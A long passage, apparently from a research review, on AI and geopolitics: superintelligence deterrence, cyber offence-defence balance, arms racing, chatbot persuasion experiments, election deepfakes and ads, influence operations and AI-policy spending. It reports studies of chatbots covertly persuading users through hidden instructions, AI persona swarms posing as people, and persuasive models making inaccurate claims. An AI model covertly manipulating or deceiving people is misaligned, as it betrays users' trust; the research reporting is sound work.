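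In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could reliably track their rivals' progress towards superintelligence. They can track chips and data centres, but a better training method is much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. A government could also mistake a new cloud-computing service for an attempt to build superintelligence. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack first. Spying would help them judge the danger, but spies could also steal what they found and speed up the race.

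In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and would make the riskiest methods less attractive, especially letting AI design its successors without human involvement. This is a reasonable defence, but it means MAIM might only slow a determined state.

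*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI but not stop it permanently. It adds that if states protect their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, missiles become the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But weak protection makes it easier for criminals or terrorists to steal a powerful model, which neither the United States nor China wants.

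Another dispute is whether AI could give one state a decisive lead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among the sceptics. Hendrycks and Khoja report his objection that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and reply that automated AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even a huge lead in AI would not defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker's plan to disable a rival's nuclear forces would have to work the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, nuclear states have much less reason to strike first. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so Fearon's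 argument can prevent a war only if it convinces them.

The leading state could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI models follow, and changing how governments control access to powerful systems. Rivals would want proof that the leader could not quietly reverse these measures. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled forces, however fast the technology develops.

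### When AI helps attackers and when it helps defenders

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the offence-defence balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win. Resilience is easier to achieve if defence requires little investment compared with attack. When attack requires less investment than defence, states gain more by striking first, and even a peaceful state has more reason to fear its neighbours.

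The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that cyberattackers need only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. But defenders also have an advantage, because most attacks take several steps and noticing any one of them can be enough to stop the attack. If an attack needs five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed, only about a third of attacks get through. AI helps attackers by making it easier to try again, and it helps defenders by monitoring every step.

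*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether AI favours attackers by having AI agents attack and defend computer systems in live contests. When the researchers counted only defences that kept services running, attackers had no statistically significant advantage in gaining initial access. This is evidence against the view that AI must favour attackers, but each contest lasted only 15 minutes, too short for most multi-step attacks to finish, whereas a state's hackers can spend months inside a network.

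Repair time matters because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. For example, if attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and hospitals need 60 days to install the repair, the hospitals are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts these times to 3 days and 40 days, both sides are faster, but the hospitals are exposed for 37 days. To avoid any exposure, the hospitals would have to install the repair within 3 days.

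AI can do part of the work of finding and repairing software flaws. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 per cent. But a hospital still has to check that a repair will not shut down equipment its patients need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can use tools that often fail.

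AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders when systems are old and slow to repair, and to help defenders more when one company can update everyone's software within hours. This balance could change over time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to help people design safer software but also to leave them with more products, and more complex ones, to defend.

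Biological weapons are harder to defend against in this way, because nobody can quickly update people's immune systems. Fearon thinks the spread of such weapons to small groups is a greater danger than war between major powers.

Cyber tools can also make a crisis between states worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. An AI system that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, so other governments may see a defensive programme as preparation for an attack. Sarah Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that states that cannot tell defence from offence tend to assume the worst and build up their forces.

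### Defence investment and the spread of military AI

Investors are putting much more money into military technology. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Total private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, and large deals for AI and drone companies drove much of it. Both figures cover more than military AI and exclude government spending.

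The figures also leave out civilian technology that armed forces use. Large US technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and armed forces can use the same cloud services and language models as businesses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this overlap makes traditional arms control impractical, because inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI systems recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware.

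The United States and China still lead in frontier AI, but Bego describes growing defence and dual-use industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 encouraged this growth by showing how useful cheap drones and commercial technology could be in war. Many governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers.

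In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams increases the danger in most cases. Ten governments would also find it harder than two to agree on a common rule. But a country that makes good drones is not necessarily racing towards superintelligence, and Bego's analysis does not cover AGI. For now, the spread of military AI probably affects the risk of flash wars and regional conflicts more than the risk of a race to dominate the world.

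### Whether falling behind is the greater danger

Supporters of a faster race think slowing down is the larger security risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve very quickly. A democracy that paused for tests might then be unable to catch up with an authoritarian rival or resist it. Rendall and colleagues find similar thinking in Washington, where a congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government launch a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

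The race models give this view some support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is further ahead in skill can take more safety precautions, so staying well ahead could make a careful country safer. Gan finds that one company achieves little by slowing down alone, which suggests that restraint by one country might not accomplish much either.

Kreps makes a different case for speed, arguing that countries are most likely to misjudge each other during the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Faster development could shorten that period, provided that governments could see enough of each other's progress. Kreps worries about leaders who misunderstand each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model understand each other perfectly and cut safety because of what they know. Kreps also assumed that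 AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives much sooner, faster development would shorten the uncertain period by less.

Critics reply that speed can itself weaken security. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that frontier companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled state hackers. A company that puts off security work to move faster could lose its lead if its models are stolen. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, so a few months' lead at the frontier would matter less.

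Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose a race it helped to start, and that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A lead also makes a country safer only if the country uses some of that lead for safety. A country six months ahead could spend three months on testing and still finish first, but it would need to know how far ahead it was and keep its rivals from stealing its models during the testing.

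## Experiments on AI and political persuasion

Political persuasion is easier to test than coups or arms races, and tens of thousands of people have taken part in randomised experiments on whether chatbots can change their opinions. A conversation of about ten minutes with a recent model that argues for one side usually changes opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. But most of the change fades within months, and few people start such a conversation unless someone pays them to.

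### The two large studies of 2025

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The model was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than in the control group. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

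Hause Lin and colleagues studied candidates instead of issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans took part in the main experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. They exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

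People's views of presidential candidates probably shift less because people already know a lot about them. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. In Canada, a week before the 2025 election, the shift was nearly three times as large as in the United States, Science in Poland reported. The shift fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from referring to facts.

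### What made the models persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models' size, training and instructions to see how much each contributed.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older training of GPT-4o, at about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, in freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
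| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much compute in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a frontier company's product or having to follow its rules.

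The small gain from tailoring is surprising because many warnings about AI in politics focus on messages designed for each voter. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between versions of the experiment. But telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models the same instruction to use information. Claude Sonnet 4 became very slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17 points to 13.

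When the AI models made more claims, they also made more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the claims made with it were inaccurate.

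The errors themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News. Rand attributes the errors to models eventually running out of good facts as they need more and more of them. In the election experiments, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

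### Newer models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. These included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, the debaters by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

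Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that information matters, although shorter and slower replies may also differ in other ways. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, so a dishonest campaign might lose little by using a model that makes errors.

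Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Newer models are also more persuasive relative to advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two earlier Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, four newer models raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by an average of 20 points, while a short video raised it by 13.5.

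In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. For example, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort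 than voting.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The experiments above paid people to have a political conversation, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

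A single open conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.05. In a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation would have changed support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which was indistinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw an argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. A passing mention also persuades less than a full discussion. Participants who were likely to see more of the arguments did, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Users of the persuasive version rated the chatbot as more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to recommend it.

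The experiment is strong evidence that a company could not easily change millions of minds by quietly editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about training a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try. They also chose an issue on which few people have firm views, so the effect in a presidential election would probably be smaller. And they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than normal use would.

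### From a shift in opinion to votes

An average shift on a scale does not translate directly into votes. A 3-point shift could mean that everyone became slightly warmer towards a candidate but nobody changed their vote, or that 3 people in 100 switched sides completely. The example below assumes that each point wins one voter in 100.

KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes an effort in a Wisconsin court election in which messages inviting more than 1 million voters to chat with AI led to more than 10,000 conversations.

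| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 per cent of a million voters reply | 10,000 conversations |
| Attention | 70 per cent send at least two messages | 7,000 conversations |
| Opinion shift | 3 points, and each point wins 1 voter in 100 | 210 supporters |
| Decay | One-third of the effect remains after a month | 70 supporters |
| Turnout | 60 per cent of them vote | 42 votes |

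The attention figure comes from a small trial by Chen and colleagues, who advertised on Meta's platforms and paid people $1 to chat. Of 102 people who wrote to the chatbot, 73 wrote at least twice. The opinion shift and decay are close to those in the US election experiment. The turnout figure is an assumption.

Forty-two votes would matter only in an extremely close race. If all of them came from the opponent, the margin would change by 84. A chatbot that moved opinions by 20 points, as newer models did on immigration, would win 280 votes under the same assumptions. If ten times as many people replied, the original chatbot would win 420.

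In a much larger estimate, Chen and colleagues calculated that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The estimate assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants and that everyone who changes their mind votes. With 60 per cent turnout, the figure falls to about 34,000.

They also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison assumes that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their survey effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 per cent, which would lower their cost to about $7 per vote, far less than a chatbot's.

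A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. If hidden persuasion raised one side's support by 1 percentage point among 10 million users and 60 per cent of them voted, that side would gain 60,000 votes. That could decide a close national election, but the true effect might be zero, and hiding a change to so many conversations would be hard. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such a change by regularly asking chatbots the same questions. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that political conversations are rare, with elections or voting coming up in about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

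These figures don't account for an opposing campaign. Each participant in the election experiments heard from one chatbot, but in a real campaign the opponent could use an equally good model to text the same voters, and the two effects might mostly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contests with debaters, point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build the models, because they could decide which positions the models will argue for.

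None of the opinion experiments observed actual voting. People may tell a researcher they have changed their mind and then vote as they always have. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly choose which voters to invite to chat with an AI, then compare turnout records. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to randomly assign whole precincts and compare their results to measure the effect on vote choice.

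### Using conversation to correct false beliefs

The same ability can make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This effect was much more durable than the opinion changes in the political experiments, possibly because a good answer to a specific piece of evidence stays convincing, while people keep hearing new arguments about politics.

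Later trials mostly support the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.36 they measured for their own open conversation about basic income.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Politicians who call a chatbot partisan could therefore weaken its corrections, even if the accusation is false.

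Although AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that it can also persuade people to believe them. Whether conversations with AI leave the public better informed will depend on what developers and campaigns tell the models to argue, and on how many people choose to discuss their doubts with them. People who distrust official sources may be the least likely to do so.

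### Coordinated AI personas

Influence operations can also persuade people outside one-on-one conversations. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI agents that pose as independent people online. The agents would keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while writing in different styles. They would also adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision.

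People often judge what is normal or reasonable by what others seem to believe. Thousands of AI personas could make an unpopular view look widely shared, and real users might then repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that these personas could harass journalists until they leave public life, or spread doubts about election officials until voters accept a postponed election.

Experiments show that AI can write persuasive text and change beliefs, and real influence operations already use it. But Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the best-studied older campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits that come from relying on human staff, who are expensive and slow to adapt.

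The wider harms are projections, which Schroeder and colleagues call "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and governed. Schroeder and colleagues did not run an experiment with a swarm. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described these swarms as a plausible near-future development.

The chatbot experiments cannot settle the question, because a swarm would work differently. Its posts would appear where people already read, so it might reach people much more easily than a chatbot that needs them to agree to a conversation. But each post would get far less attention than a nine-minute chat. Researchers could test the central claim on a mock social network by randomly varying how many accounts are AI personas, then measuring what participants think most people believe and whether participants' own views shift to match.

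## AI in recent elections, political spending and government

Political campaigns, foreign propagandists and security agencies already use AI. Several organisations have tried to measure how much, and they found rapid growth, especially in US campaign advertising. There is little evidence that AI has changed the result of an election, but few of these organisations could have detected such a change.

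### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many officials feared that deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale. In an early case that January, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an AI-generated copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and a US regulator later fined Kramer $6 million.

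Later reviews found less deception than people had feared. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* describes a study by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during that year's European elections and almost no evidence that they affected the results, because most people who saw them already agreed with them. Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who expect AI to change politics slowly, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI presenters to hide their identities from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the people behind the deceptive half could have misled voters just as cheaply without AI.

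Some parties used AI openly. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party posted a video in which an AI version of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, soon became president. His victory is not evidence that the video won votes, since Golkar's support could have helped him in many other ways.

Safeguards may also have limited the harm. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* lists several: Meta required political advertisers to disclose AI use, TikTok labelled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services and blocked images of real people. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher, told PolitiFact that attention from officials, researchers and the public had mattered. If so, the limited harm in 2024 is a poor guide to an election with weaker safeguards or better video tools.

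Small effects on votes are also hard to detect. Suppose a deepfake shifts 1 per cent of the people who see it from one candidate to the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift in a close race, a researcher would need to survey about 39,000 people who saw the deepfake and 39,000 similar people who did not. Ordinary election polls interview one or two thousand people. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so an effect too small for a poll to detect could still decide a state. The 2024 reviews are reasonable evidence against dramatic effects, which would probably have shown up in polling, but they provide very little evidence about small ones.

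### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI was a normal part of US campaign advertising. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in those elections, over 3,000 times the amount for 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. Deck (2026) reports these figures in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab, and took the $187 million total from Poynter, a journalism institute.

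Deck's short item does not explain how the total was calculated. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has described its own method in detail. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its staff followed news stories about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI label, and looked for AI images in the ads they were already tracking. They took spending estimates for each ad from AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising. The count covers broadcast television, streaming and online ads.

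The Wesleyan Media Project repeated the count as the election approached, and published the first results in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By the October count, political advertisers had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads (Greenwood, 2026; Rogelberg, 2026).

| Count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with an AI label |
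|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads for 2024. Dividing $187 million by that amount gives roughly the multiple Deck reported, so the post-election total may well be a later version of the same count. If so, it does not independently confirm the earlier totals.

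Even at $187 million, identified AI ads made up less than 3 per cent of total campaign ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because nobody can reliably recognise AI in every ad. The count also leaves out videos that spread without paid promotion. In California, for example, fans of the candidate Spencer Pratt made many of the AI videos that helped bring him to public attention.

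The $187 million and $137 million figures also don't separate deceptive "AI-made" ads from other ones. A campaign that uses AI for two seconds of people shaking hands counts the same as one that invents a speech by its opponent. The best-known example of an invented speech came from the Senate race in Texas, where an ad by the Republican, Ken Paxton, showed an AI version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender.

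Because the staff searched for AI labels, labelled ads were easier to find, and the true proportion with a label is probably below 27 per cent. The drop in the labelled share since May could mean that campaigns became less open, or that the staff got better at spotting unlabelled ads. No federal law requires a label. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that cover political ads, most commonly labelling rules, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

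Campaigns have a reason to avoid labelling AI ads where the law doesn't require it. Greenwood cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 per cent of likely voters thought it unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something the opponent never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that AI ads can backfire on the campaigns that run them. If labels reduce trust in a campaign, then in states without a labelling law, campaigns that disclose their use of AI are at a disadvantage to those that hide it.

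Republican sponsors accounted for 88 per cent of the October spending and Democratic sponsors for 12 per cent of the ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the gap reflects the Republican Party's more favourable view of AI, which makes its voters less likely to object. In a survey of consultants, more Republican than Democratic professionals reported using AI every day, which supports this explanation. The gap is stronger evidence of which party adopted the tools first than of which party deceived voters more, because the published split includes harmless uses.

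The Republicans did badly in the midterms, and Talarico won in Texas even though only a third of the ad spending in that race between 12 and 25 October favoured him. His win suggests that a realistic deepfake and a lot of money are not enough to win. But election results alone cannot show whether the AI ads helped, because nobody knows how Paxton would have done without them. The ads may have won some votes in a bad year for the party, or lost some by annoying people. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

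### Russian and Iranian influence operations

Foreign governments have used the same tools in secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed the accounts involved.

The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region, and hired local people to do its research. OpenAI concluded that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The employees seem to have written much of the published material without AI. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and to write progress reports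 for their superiors. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work also seemed designed to affect politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Posting increased after war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also used AI to write large numbers of comments on social media.

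NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories the operators placed in established media reached a much wider audience than their fake social media accounts did. Some Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian comments appeared to get little attention. The operators also said in internal reports that one of their stories had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had good reason to exaggerate to their superiors, so OpenAI's own checks are more useful.

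These operations look very little like the swarms of independent AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues warned about. The operators got their widest reach with an old technique, getting a false story into a real newspaper, and AI mostly saved them time on the supporting paperwork and forgeries. This could change as AI agents improve. An official's denial shows only that a claim became visible. Nobody has measured how many readers believed it, or whether it changed their view of Ukraine or their vote.

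### Money spent to shape AI law

Companies and donors also spend openly on elections to try to influence how governments regulate AI. Much of this money goes through super PACs, US groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry-backed group is Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has backed federal action to override state AI laws. On the other side, several newer groups and individual donors, some of them AI researchers, support candidates who favour safety rules. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, puts their combined spending at $48 million.

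| Group | View of AI regulation | Known funds | Known spending by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Wants federal law to override state rules | Over $100 million at launch | $28.4 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Favours safety rules | $11.7 million raised | $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future |
| Tomorrow Together | Favours safety rules | Not stated | $4 million announced |
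| Public First, backed by Anthropic | Favours safety rules | Not stated | A recent $3 million gift to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate |
| All safety groups and individual donors | Favour safety rules | Not stated | $48 million |

The top and bottom rows of the table measure different things, so they do not show that the safety side outspent the industry. The safety side's $48 million combines many groups and individual donors, while the industry's $28.4 million covers one network of PACs. That figure leaves out other industry money, including what Meta has put into its own political groups. A fair comparison would add up every company, group and donor on each side, using the same rules for both.

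Leading the Future's launch figure of $100 million also overstates what it had available. Its spending and its remaining cash of just over $20 million add up to about half of that, so much of the rest either never arrived or paid for costs that the spending figure leaves out. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift, partly because OpenAI employees objected, and a representative of Conway said Conway regretted contributing.

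Hashim thinks Leading the Future misjudged voters, who overwhelmingly want AI regulation. He acknowledges that reporting by his own publication, Transformer, may have encouraged the revolt at OpenAI, so he isn't a detached observer. The group described its aims differently to Curi. It argued that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

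Both sides describe their spending as a defence against the other's. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gives to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he started giving after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target. But the safety groups use some of the same methods, and some Democrats have complained that Guardrails Alliance's attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

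The most expensive contest shows how hard it is to influence policy by spending on elections. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group has also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The spending may have helped defeat Bores, but it did not produce a Congress less inclined to regulate.

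These political donations do not pay for safety tests, research or safeguards. A $1 million donation to a candidate may eventually lead a government to require such work, or it may achieve nothing. Counting the donations as safety investment would make the safety effort look larger before they had reduced any danger.

### Governments as users

The clearest evidence that a state has used automated analysis against its own population comes from Xinjiang, in western China. Police there combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. According to a leaked government document, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that they called training centres, and arrested another 706.

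False leads did little to hinder the authorities in Xinjiang, because they were willing to detain most of the people on the list without establishing that they had done anything wrong. The case shows that a government can turn an automatically generated list into mass detention within days. It does not show that AI lets a state control a population with fewer staff, because the system predates modern language models and relied on a huge police force.

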